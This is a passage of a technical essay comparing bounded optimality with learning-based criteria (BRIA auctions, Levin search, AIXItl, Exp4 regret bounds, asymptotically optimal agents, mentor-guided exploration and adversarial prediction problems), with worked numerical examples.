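The three rules from the earlier example show how assuming the wrong distribution of deadlines can reduce a program's value. When the deadline was equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, running rule 2 alone and running rule 1 followed by rule 2 were both worth 0.25. A designer might install one of these programs when the deadline in fact always comes at the same time.

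| Actual deadline | Rule 2 alone | Rule 1, then rule 2 | Best program for this deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 (rule 1) |
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 (rule 2) |
| 8 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 (rule 3) |

An agent that runs only rule 2 earns nothing if the deadline is 4 seconds, because the rule does not finish in time. Running rule 1 first leaves too little time for rule 2 if the deadline is 6 seconds. Both programs are boundedly optimal for the distribution the designer assumed, so she cannot use the definition of bounded optimality to choose between them.

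Adding rule 3 after rule 2 makes no difference under the assumed deadline distribution, but it can help if that assumption is wrong. If the deadline can actually come at any moment in the first 20 seconds, the longer program is worth 0.455, compared with 0.375 for rule 2 alone.

A slightly wrong distribution also does limited damage. If the designer's assumption holds in nine cases out of ten and the remaining deadlines follow some other pattern, her program can fall short of the best one by at most 0.07 on average, because it can lose no more than 0.7 in each of the other cases. The 4-second deadline does so much harm because it makes her assumption wrong every time.

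### One program for all deadlines

Russell and Subramanian respond to the difficulty of strict optimality by relaxing the standard. Let V*(l, M, n, **E**) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of M that is k times faster or has k times the memory. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

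V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**).

Once problems are complex enough, the program needs only a faster or larger machine to match every rival. The definition assumes a faster machine rather than more time because these programs control how long they compute.

The usual standard for algorithms is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. If a program only has to return a correct answer, and sooner is better, it is asymptotically bounded optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor k of the best possible. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded optimal program "unless k were enormous".

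With this relaxation, a designer who knows nothing about the deadlines can use a universal program. It runs the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. In the three-rule example, no rule finishes within 1 second, rule 1 is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and rule 3 is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs rule 1 twice, then rule 3.

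Doubling the deadlines limits wasted time. Suppose the best program for the agent's actual situation delivers its answer at time T. One part of the universal program is optimal for some deadline between T and 2T. All the earlier parts together take less time than that deadline, so the universal program completes this part before 4T. The universal program has an equally good answer by time T on a machine four times as fast.

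On such a machine, rule 1 first finishes after half a second and rule 3 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, the universal program has a value of 0.5525, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. If the deadline always comes at 4 seconds, the universal program has a value of 0.7. In Russell and Subramanian's simulated mail sorter, the universal program on the faster machine also sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the optimal program for each arrival rate.

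Most of this gain comes from the faster machine. On the original machine, rule 3 would not finish until 11 seconds had passed, and the universal program would be worth only 0.16. A designer with the faster machine who also knew the deadline distribution could run rule 3 alone and get 0.5775. On equal machines, not knowing the distribution therefore lowers the value by about 4% at the higher speed and 36% at the lower.

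A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if interrupted. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains that running such an algorithm for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on guarantees that, at any interruption time t, the longest completed run lasted at least t/4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), no schedule can improve on the factor of four in the worst case, and under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it.

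A designer with some idea of the deadline can use it to choose the length of the first run. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the doubling can start from any length. Suppose she thinks a deadline of 12 seconds is likely. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, the longest run completed by then is 4 seconds, since the 8-second run would finish at 15 seconds. With runs of 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds, the agent completes the 6-second run at 10.5 seconds.

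*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) covers the case where the designer has a distribution over possible deadlines. It measures a schedule's consistency (its performance if the distribution is right) separately from its robustness (its worst-case ratio for any deadline). Bounded optimality considers only expected performance, but a designer who doubts her distribution has good reason to look at both measures.

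The universal program still requires considerable knowledge. Its designer must find a good program for each known deadline, which means knowing how good the rules are. The designer doesn't need to know how the value of an action depends on time, but does need to know which actions are better. If no signal announces the deadline and each second of thought reduces the value of the action, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have it stop at a preset level of quality, which the designer can't set without knowing the size of that reduction.

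### Letting the machine search

A designer can install a program that searches through all other programs instead of finding a good one herself. Leonid Levin published such a method in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring, where one can check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, and stops when some program returns a correct answer. Hutter explains that the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running and checking any l-bit program that solves the problem.

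If a 20-bit program can solve the problem in a second, Levin search needs at most about 12 days. If the shortest program that works in a second has 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, the limit is about 4 × 10^22 years. Asymptotic analysis ignores the factor 2^l, where l is the program's length in bits, because it does not depend on the size of the input, but it is the kind of enormous k that Russell and Subramanian wanted to exclude.

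Hutter's own algorithm replaces the large factor with a small one. It spends a tenth of its time looking for proofs that some program computes the right function within a stated time, another tenth calculating these time limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit so far. Let t_p(x) be the proven limit for program p on input x, and let s_p(x) be the time needed to calculate that limit. The algorithm then takes at most

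5·t_p(x) + d_p·s_p(x) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. By considering only programs with proofs, it avoids Blum's theorem. It also works for problems such as matrix multiplication, where checking an answer may be as much work as finding one.

The difficulty is now in the constants. Because the algorithm goes through all possible proofs in order, c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter admits his bounds for the constants are "tremendous", and he notes that even a much smaller constant can make a method useless. For example, the number of steps in one known procedure for multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n^2.81, but he says the ordinary procedure, which takes about 2n³ steps, is faster for every n that occurs in practice.

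In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) claims a running time of order l²·t_p(x), where l is the length of the proof. If this held with the same constant for all problems, the algorithm would solve NP-hard problems efficiently, because the proof that a puzzle has a solution can be nearly as short as the solution itself. That would be very surprising, so it seems safer to assume that the constant includes the time needed to find the proof.

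Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* applies the idea to agents that act in an unknown environment. The designer of his agent, AIXItl, sets a maximum length l for programs, a maximum time t per decision and a length l_P for proofs. Each program proposes an action and states how much future reward it expects to earn. The agent is built and run as follows:

1. Before its first decision, AIXItl checks every string of length l_P and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overstate their expected reward.
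2. In each round, it runs all the remaining programs of at most l bits for at most t steps each.
3. It takes the action of the program that claims the highest reward.

AIXItl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within these limits for which a proof of length l_P or less shows that it never overestimates its reward. But each decision takes on the order of 2^l·t steps, and the preparation takes l_P²·2^(l_P), which is usually far more. AIXItl also cannot use a program that acts well but lacks provable reward estimates for its actions.

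AIXItl also needs a distribution over environments. The expected rewards in the proofs come from a universal distribution that includes every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The designer doesn't have to describe the problems she expects, but she has to accept the assumption that environments with shorter programs are more likely.

### The learner's overhead

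Like AIXItl, a BRIA follows the highest promise, which it selects by auction, but it does not require proofs. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth when the agent tests it. AIXItl therefore uses computation before its first decision to ensure that promises are reliable, whereas a BRIA makes some bad choices while learning which ones are.

The builder of a BRIA needs a list of hypotheses and a way of giving the agent a reward between 0 and 1 after each decision. She doesn't need a distribution of task environments or any estimate of how good the hypotheses are. The order of the list partly replaces a distribution, because earlier hypotheses get larger allowances. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), the tenth hypothesis gets a hundredth as much as the first. She should therefore put the most promising hypotheses near the top, if she can identify them.

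Theorem 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues also states what the agent costs to run. If the hypotheses take O(g(t)) time in round t, the auction takes O(g(t)·q(t)), where q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as the machine can calculate q(t) itself in O(g(t)) time. The factor q(t) is the product of two numbers:

q(t) = (number of active hypotheses) × (largest constant among them).

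The proof also includes g(t) in this product, apparently by mistake, since the total would then contain it twice. The number of active hypotheses has to grow because every hypothesis on an infinite list must eventually get a chance to bid. The constants grow because O(g(t)) allows one hypothesis 3·g(t) steps and another 1,000·g(t), with no upper limit on the constant across the whole list.

For example, suppose hypothesis i takes i·g(t) steps and joins the auction in round 2^i. In round 1,000 there are 9 active hypotheses and the overhead is at most 81. In round 1,000,000 there are 19 and the overhead is at most 361. If hypothesis i joined in round 2^(2^i) instead, only 4 would be active after a million rounds and the overhead would be at most 16. But the fifth would not join until round 4,294,967,296, even if it was the best on the list.

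Theorem 2 shows that some of this overhead is unavoidable. An agent that covers all hypotheses computable in O(g(t)) time cannot itself be computable in O(g(t)) time if, in infinitely many rounds, it has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1. This condition holds in almost any interesting problem.

The proof is by contradiction. If the agent ran in O(g(t)) time, some hypothesis in the set could run the agent's program to compute its choice in advance. Call one such hypothesis Contrary. Whenever there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, Contrary recommends an option the agent will not take and promises a reward of 1. In all other rounds, it promises 0.

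Contrary outpromises the agent infinitely often, so the agent must have evidence against it. But the agent can never test Contrary's promises of 1, because it never takes the option Contrary recommends. Tests in other rounds cannot lower Contrary's record, since no reward is below 0. The record therefore never falls to minus infinity, so the agent does not cover Contrary, which contradicts the assumption.

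Contrary's advice may be terrible. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 0.6 and a sure 0.1. If it takes the 0.6, Contrary recommends the 0.1 and promises that it will pay 1. To show that this promise is false, the agent has to take the 0.1 from time to time when Contrary recommends it. It can do so only if Contrary cannot compute the agent's choice in time, and the additional factor q(t) is enough to ensure that Contrary cannot.

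The same argument works without any time limit. No computable agent can cover all computable hypotheses, because one of those hypotheses would be the agent's own Contrary. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* similarly suggests, in discussing AIXItl, that the ideal agent may not exist, meaning one that needs at most time t per decision and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit.

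### Equal rivals and weaker ones

A boundedly optimal program is compared with other programs on the same machine, whereas a BRIA is compared with hypotheses that each have less computing power than it does. Russell and Subramanian's relaxed standard similarly compares a program on a fast machine with programs on a slower one. That program's advantage is a fixed factor k, while the BRIA's advantage grows without limit, though its builder can make the growth as slow as they like.

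How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a machine can carry out a billion steps per decision and divides them equally among 1,000 hypotheses, so that each has a million. A simple chess search that considers 30 moves in every position takes 900 times as long to look ahead one more move for each side, so each hypothesis would search about one move per side less deeply than a single program using the whole machine. But if a task took 100 million steps and an incomplete calculation was worthless, none of the hypotheses could do it, although a single program using the whole machine easily could.

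No fixed machine can run a BRIA for an infinite list of hypotheses, because the work per round would eventually exceed its capacity. The builder can stop adding hypotheses when the machine is full, and the agent will then learn only from those it already has. This shortened learner is one of the programs the machine can run, so the boundedly optimal program must score at least as well on the designer's distribution. But if the designer cannot find that program, the learner may well do better than the best one she did find, especially if she was wrong about the problems the agent would face.

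## Guarantees from the first decision and guarantees in the limit

A learner may eventually do better than the program a designer would have installed, but this may take a very long time. Bounded optimality counts every decision from the first, because a program's value is its expected utility over the agent's whole history. The BRIA criterion concerns only behavior in the limit of infinitely many decisions.

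Suppose each of an agent's first 100 decisions is a choice between a bet on a remote binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6. A designer who treats the digits as coin tosses will install a program that takes the sure payment every time and earns 60. An agent that bets all 100 times will earn about 50, and it may still satisfy the BRIA criterion. But the designer's guarantee holds only on average over the environments she expects. If she expected the wrong ones, her program may do badly throughout.

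### Why a BRIA's early mistakes do not count

Take any agent that satisfies the criterion and replace its first N choices and estimates with the worst possible ones. Assume that this does not affect the options and rewards in later rounds.

The agent still does not overestimate in the limit. Estimates and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each of the N rounds can raise the total overestimation by at most 2, and the average after T rounds rises by at most 2N/T, which goes to zero as T grows. If N is a million, the average after a trillion rounds rises by at most 0.000002.

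Coverage also still holds. If the agent rejected a hypothesis only finitely often before, it still does, because it now rejects the hypothesis at most N more times. If it rejected the hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record was going to minus infinity. Leaving the first N rounds out of the tests changes that record by at most N, so it still goes to minus infinity.

No finite stretch of behaviour can therefore show whether an agent satisfies the criterion. The theorems about guaranteed and random payoffs have the same limitation, because they describe only the agent's average reward in the limit. Anyone who wants to know how an agent behaves in its first million decisions has to study a particular algorithm, such as the auction.

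Asymptotic bounded optimality, the relaxed standard that allows a program a faster machine than its rivals, also involves a limit, but in the complexity of problems rather than the number of decisions. Suppose a mail sorter runs such a program, complexity is the number of digits in a postcode, and the guarantee begins above eight digits. The sorter may do badly on five-digit postcodes for as long as it runs, because experience does not extend the guarantee to simpler problems. If all the postcodes have ten digits, the guarantee applies from the first letter. A BRIA's guarantee does not depend on the length of the postcodes, but the BRIA may missort the first million letters.

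### How long a good hypothesis may have to wait

In the auction, no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so a hypothesis with excellent advice may have to wait until it has received enough allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues do not calculate how long this takes, but simple arithmetic gives the answer for their example, in which hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. If the hypothesis starts with nothing and wins no auctions, its wealth after N rounds is

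(1/i²) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or about (ln N + 0.58)/i²,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since no promise exceeds 1, the hypothesis can afford any promise once its wealth reaches 1. This takes about 0.56·e^(i²) rounds, with e ≈ 2.718.

An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) shrinks more slowly and also meets the conditions of the proof. Wealth then grows to about 2√N/i² after N rounds, so it reaches 1 after roughly i⁴/4 rounds when i is large.

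| Hypothesis | Rounds to reach wealth 1 with 1/(n·i²) | Rounds to reach wealth 1 with 1/(√n·i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 7 |
| 3 | 4,550 | 27 |
| 4 | about 5 million | 76 |
| 5 | about 40 billion | 175 |
| 10 | about 1.5 × 10^43 | about 2,570 |

The version of the auction that a computer can run gives hypothesis i its allowance only from round i + 1 on, which makes the wait somewhat longer. With the original allowance, hypothesis 3 would need about 28,000 rounds instead of 4,550.

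The more generous allowance weakens the bound on overestimation, because the agent can overestimate by as much as it has handed out. After a million rounds, the bound is about 0.0033 per round, compared with 0.000024 for the original allowance. This seems acceptable if it means hypothesis 10 is considered after a few thousand rounds. The generous allowance also lets a hypothesis recover from bad luck sooner. If hypothesis 3 loses all its wealth in round 1,000, it accumulates another 0.5 by about round 1,150 with the generous allowance, but not until about round 90,000 with the original.

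A hypothesis may win much earlier if the other bids are low. Suppose no other hypothesis ever bids more than 0.5. Hypothesis 5 then needs only slightly more than 0.5 to win, so with the original allowance it can win after about 150,000 rounds instead of 40 billion. If its advice earns 0.9, it pays about 0.5, receives 0.9, and can bid 0.9 in the next round.

Some hypotheses must wait, whatever allowance is chosen. If m hypotheses have each received a full unit by round T, the agent has handed out at least m units. The proof requires the total handed out, divided by T, to go to zero, so m must grow more slowly than T. If a builder wants the bound on average overestimation to be 0.01 after a million rounds, the agent can hand out at most 10,000 units, enough for every program of up to 12 bits. Giving a unit to every program of up to 40 bits within the same bound would take about 220 trillion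 rounds.

If the list of hypotheses is short, the builder can avoid much of the delay by giving each one a starting wealth of 1. A hypothesis whose promises always hold never loses money, so it can afford its full promise in every round, including the first. The agent's estimate is therefore never below the highest of these reliable promises. It follows from the proof that the auction does not overestimate that, after any number of rounds, the agent's total overestimation is at most the total starting wealth plus the allowances. With 1,000 hypotheses and the original allowance, the agent's total reward over the first million rounds falls short of the reliable promises by at most 1,024, or about 0.001 per round. This guarantee covers only promises that never fail. A hypothesis that bets on random payoffs can lose its starting wealth through bad luck and may then have to wait.

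### Regret after a finite number of rounds

Some bandit algorithms have finite guarantees that also cover rules whose payoffs vary. In the setting described in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), N rules (called experts) give advice about K options in each round, and the learner picks one option and sees only its result. Because the learner may choose at random, the guarantees concern its expected regret, which is how far its expected total reward after T rounds falls short of the best single rule's. The textbook counts losses instead of rewards, which leaves the regret unchanged.

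An algorithm called Exp4 keeps regret low by choosing at random. It gives every rule a weight, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and then repeats these steps:

1. It takes each option with a probability equal to the total weight of the rules that recommend it.
2. It divides the loss from the chosen option by the probability of choosing that option, and charges the result to every rule that recommended it.
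3. It reduces the weight of each rule exponentially in its charge and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose rules with 20% of the weight recommend an option that will lose 0.5. The learner takes this option with probability 0.2 and, if it does, records an estimated loss of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each of those rules. The other 80% of the time, it records a loss of zero for them. The average estimate is 0.5, the option's true loss, so the learner's estimate for each rule is right on average even though it usually does not see the result of the rule's advice. Each result also provides information about every rule that recommended the chosen option, so the learner can compare a great many rules at once.

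*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves that Exp4's expected regret is at most

√(2TK ln N)

if the designer knows T in advance and sets the rate at which weights fall accordingly. (The theorem as printed exchanges N and K, but its proof gives this formula.) If she does not know T, she can lower the rate over time, and the bound becomes 2√(TK ln N). *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives the same order of growth on the condition that one of the rules recommends all options equally.

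With 1,000 rules and two options, the bound on regret is about 526 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.053 per round. A million rules raise it only to 0.074 per round, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. After a million rounds, the bound for a million rules is 0.0074 per round. That bound is uninformative for the first 55 rounds, when it is larger than the most the learner could lose, but it limits the regret from then on, so learning can come with a guarantee long before the limit.

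This guarantee requires a lot of computation. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that Exp4 takes on the order of N + K steps per round, so it becomes very slow when there are many rules. Suppose the rules are all the programs of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion in total. With two options, the regret bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 11,400 rounds. But the learner has to run every program in every round, and at a billion programs a second each round would take 37 minutes. The textbook adds that faster methods with good regret exist for some important special cases.

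Exp4's guarantee also has conditions that the BRIA criterion does not require. Like other bandit guarantees, it assumes that the options the learner does not take also have rewards, and that these rewards do not depend on the outcome of the learner's random choice. If the environment predicts the learner, low regret does not always mean high reward.

Exp4 needs a finite list of rules. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, prove a finite bound for an infinite list, but the numbers are discouraging. Each rule i has a weight w_i, and the weights add up to at most 1. In the simplest version of their algorithm, the rule may take part from round (1/w_i)^8 on, and the expected regret relative to that rule is of order

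(1/w_i)^11 + ln(1/w_i)·T^(7/8)·√(ln T).

If a program of l bits has weight 2^(−l), a 10-bit program may not take part until round 2^80, or about 10^24. Poland and Hutter consider a good strategy that takes 500 bits to write down, for which the first term of the bound has more than 1,600 digits. They conclude that their bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of rules, and doubt that the algorithm would learn quickly anyway. After a million rounds, it would still explore at random about 3% of the time, even if it had long since identified the bad rules.

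An infinite list therefore slows both their algorithm and the BRIA auction. It seems a learner can have a useful guarantee after a moderate number of decisions if its builder keeps the list short or uses a great deal of computation. The BRIA criterion requires neither, and it doesn't specify a time by which the agent must behave well.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these bounds measure rewards along the path the agent actually takes. Poland and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that starts in heaven and can pray or curse. It suffers no loss as long as it prays, but if it curses even once, it goes to hell and suffers the maximum loss forever. An agent without prior knowledge has to curse to find out what cursing does. Afterwards its regret is low despite the maximum loss, because praying in hell is no better than cursing there.

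Poland and Hutter's own algorithm can learn about some delayed effects by letting a chosen rule control the agent for longer and longer periods. This works if the best rule can bring the agent back to a good state within a fixed number of rounds. But suppose an agent in hell at time t can return to heaven only by praying for t rounds in a row, so that returning takes longer the later it starts. Poland and Hutter find that their algorithm explores so much that the agent almost surely ends up in hell permanently.

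In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied what an agent could achieve if it had to do well in every computable environment, including those where actions have lasting consequences. They define the value of a policy from a given moment as a discounted average of its future rewards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, goes to zero in every environment, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

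"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that no deterministic agent with computable discounting can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and each round's reward counts 10% less than the previous round's. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row, since each such run forgoes too much reward. A second environment is identical up to that point, but after it, three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent never discovers this and keeps getting about 1/2, although always choosing "down" would be worth about 0.73.

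No deterministic agent that a computer can run can achieve weak optimality either. If a computer can run the agent, it can also run an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different one, so the agent always receives 0. This argument does not apply to an agent that chooses at random, and some later agents use randomness to achieve asymptotic optimality.

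Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They count losing this ability as incapacitation. Even a pen gives a person some capacity to destroy herself, so an agent that could not find any way to destroy itself would have very little power to act.

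The proof assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. If the agent tried some course of action only finitely often, it could not rule out a computable environment in which trying it once more would lead to maximal rewards forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak optimality when opportunities for destruction come up in a lasting share of rounds.

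Yet an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its present position, and no policy can do well from inside a trap. Lattimore and Hutter had also noticed this and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

The BRIA criterion has the same weakness. Suppose that in every round an agent can either take a sure reward of 0.5 or press a button that pays nothing and makes every option pay nothing from then on. One hypothesis always recommends the button and promises 1. If the agent never presses it, its rewards stay at 0.5, so its estimate must be below 1 infinitely often, because it must not overestimate on average. The hypothesis then outpromises the agent infinitely often without ever failing a test. Coverage forbids this, so any agent that covers the hypothesis must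 eventually press the button.

After that, the agent earns 0 in every round. If it lowers its estimates to 0 and keeps testing the hypothesis, the hypothesis's record falls by 1 per test, and the agent satisfies both requirements. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs still holds because no option now guarantees more than 0. So the criterion requires the agent to ruin its prospects, and the agent still meets the criterion afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues state that their agent maximises only the current reward, but here pressing the button is a bad choice even for the current round.

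A designer who knows what the button does will install a program that never presses it, since under bounded optimality the lost rewards lower the score of any program that does. This protection depends on what she knows. Suppose she thinks that pressing the button has a 60% chance of setting the reward for every later option to 1 and a 40% chance of setting it to 0. Over 1,000 rounds, pressing at once has an expected total reward of about 600, compared with 500 for never pressing. The boundedly optimal program therefore presses the button, despite the 40% chance that every later reward will be 0.

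### Prior knowledge and mentors

The theorem from Cohen and colleagues applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. In an online discussion titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that he knows the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and so needs much less exploration than the theorem requires. One of the paper's authors replied that he himself is only fairly sure of this, and that under realistic uncertainty an agent has to give up some knowledge or risk destruction. Ruling out dangerous or fanciful environments would reduce the need to explore, but it takes the kind of prior knowledge that bounded optimality requires from a designer.

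The builder of a BRIA can supply such knowledge through the list of hypotheses. If no hypothesis on the list recommends the button, the criterion no longer forces the agent to press it. But a list of all efficient programs includes many that recommend it, so the builder has to know about the button to leave those programs out.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its initial beliefs can stop exploring, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, though the agent thinks there is an even chance that this round will never come. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per round. Trying the second action in the first round has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first action. But if the agent tries the second action in round 100 and gets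 nothing, the expected value of another attempt is at most about 0.455, so it stops trying. It may miss a large reward as a result, but given its beliefs, stopping is the better choice.

In the discussion, the author replied that such an agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance. How much it explores depends entirely on its initial beliefs, and almost any policy is optimal for some initial beliefs. A commenter looked for a standard between the two but found it hard to avoid returning to expected utility, because looking for strategies that do well over a distribution of environments already means maximising expected utility over that distribution. The commenter also suggested considering only strategies too simple to contain the best answer from the start, which is close to Russell and Subramanian's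 restriction to programs that a given machine can run.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause a disaster while exploring, such as a pilot if the task is flying.

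A mentor who vetoed dangerous actions would interfere less with the agent, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach where the mentor can recognise the danger. They doubt that the mentor always can, since a person may avoid a complicated and unfamiliar course of action without knowing that it is dangerous. Mentee's exploration is limited to what the mentor would actually do, but the rest of its behaviour still depends on its own beliefs about which actions bring reward. It is guaranteed to match the mentor eventually, but not by any particular time.

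## When the environment predicts the agent or its designer

A designer who knows what a dangerous button does can build an agent that never presses it. But even complete knowledge doesn't help an agent if an option's payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by having a designer choose the agent's program, which works as long as the environment does not also predict the designer's choice.

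### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which they adapted from an earlier paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agent with a deterministic program chooses between two options:

- option A pays 1/2 for certain;
- option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and otherwise pays 0.

Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always takes the option that has the higher payoff. It knows its own program, so it also knows what it will choose.

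1. If the program chooses A, the agent knows that B is worth 1. Since 1 is more than 1/2, the agent must choose B.
2. If the program chooses B, the agent knows that B is worth 0, so it must choose A.

In both cases, expected utility theory requires the program to choose something other than what it chooses, which no agent can do. More computation would not help here, unlike in the bet on a remote digit of pi, where the theory's advice was consistent but took too much computation to follow.

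The agent would avoid the contradiction if it were uncertain about its own choice. If it thinks it will choose A with probability q, B seems to be worth q. It then takes A when q is below 1/2 and B when q is above 1/2, in each case the action it had thought less likely. Only q = 1/2 leaves it indifferent, and an omniscient agent cannot hold that belief because its choice follows from its program.

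Oesterheld and colleagues call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but point out that ordinary games have the same features. Each player tries to predict the other's choice, and each may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong. If the players are programs, they may be able to read each other's code.

A designer outside the problem avoids this difficulty. Every program that takes A scores 1/2, and every program that takes B scores 0, so she installs one that takes A. No deterministic program can score 1, because it would have to choose A when the offer runs it and B when the agent runs it. When the designer considers a program that takes B, she imagines changing both the agent's choice and the program that the offer runs. The omniscient agent instead evaluates B given the program it already has.

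### Making the same offer to the designer

Now suppose the environment predicts the designer. She must install program X or program Y, and she chooses between them using a fixed procedure, such as a computer search. The environment contains a copy of this procedure. An agent running X earns 1/2, while an agent running Y earns 1 if the procedure selects X and 0 otherwise.

| Program the procedure selects | Value of X | Value of Y | Best program |
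|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1 | Y |
| Y | 1/2 | 0 | X |

Whichever program the designer selects, the other one is better. Assuming that she is logically omniscient and always selects the best program therefore leads to the same contradiction as it did for the agent.

Bounded optimality is still well defined here, because each row of the table has a program with the highest value. But the designer's procedure cannot select that program, however much computing power she has, so proving that a best program exists doesn't guarantee that a designer can install it. This is one way a designer could run into the paradoxes that Oesterheld and colleagues warn about.

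Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality begins with a fixed distribution of environments. For many designers, this works in practice. The rate at which letters reach a mail sorter, for example, doesn't depend on which neural network its designer is about to choose. But suppose a firm sells trading programs, and a rival has studied how the firm's engineers test and select them. The rival may be able to predict which program they will release and prepare for it. The engineers then can't begin with a fixed distribution, because the distribution depends on their own choice.

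A second designer who chose the first one's procedure would again have an easy task, because procedures that select X lead to a payoff of 1/2 and those that select Y lead to 0. But the environment could also predict the second designer. Moving the choice up a level helps only if the environment does not predict choices at that level.

### The view from outside

In a passage headed "Viewing the problem from outside", Demski and Garrabrant explain why decision problems look easier to the people who invent them. The inventor describes a problem and then tries different agents in it. This assumes that the world divides into an agent and an environment, and that the agent can be replaced with any other. Demski and Garrabrant think most of the difficulty lies in making this division. An agent inside the world can't observe how its results depend on its program, because it only sees what happens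 with the program it has.

Copies of the agent make the division harder. If a predictor has a copy of the agent's program, a designer who imagines giving the agent a different program must decide whether the copy changes too. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer she should assume it does, because the offer runs whatever program the agent has. But if the offer ran an old version that chose A, a new program that chose B would earn 1.

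A predictor might also have only a rough model of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent fully controls what its exact copies do and has less control over agents that resemble it, but they don't know how this would work. A designer who knows how the predictor was built can avoid the question by treating the predictor as another part of the environment.

The designer loses this advantage when the environment responds to her. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so the mapmaker cannot make it accurate, however much she knows about roads. The designer choosing between X and Y is in the same position.

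Demski and Garrabrant also discuss a 2012 proposal by Orseau and Ring, who define an agent's intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant object that real agents cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. This objection seems less damaging to bounded optimality as a standard for engineers, because an engineer, though part of the universe, is usually outside the problem her program will face. It matters more for an agent that redesigns itself.

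### Deciding how to decide

Designers also have limited time and computing power, so choosing a program well is itself a hard decision. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, starts from Savage's question about whether expected utility theory can allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. Some economists had assumed that people who cannot find the best action use the best procedure for choosing one. Lipman asks why someone who chooses actions imperfectly would choose procedures perfectly. A procedure for choosing procedures raises the same question, and so on without end.

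In one of his examples, a person can take either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She could try to test the number, but she may not know how long this would take or whether her calculator can do it. She might therefore first buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which she may have further ways to reduce.

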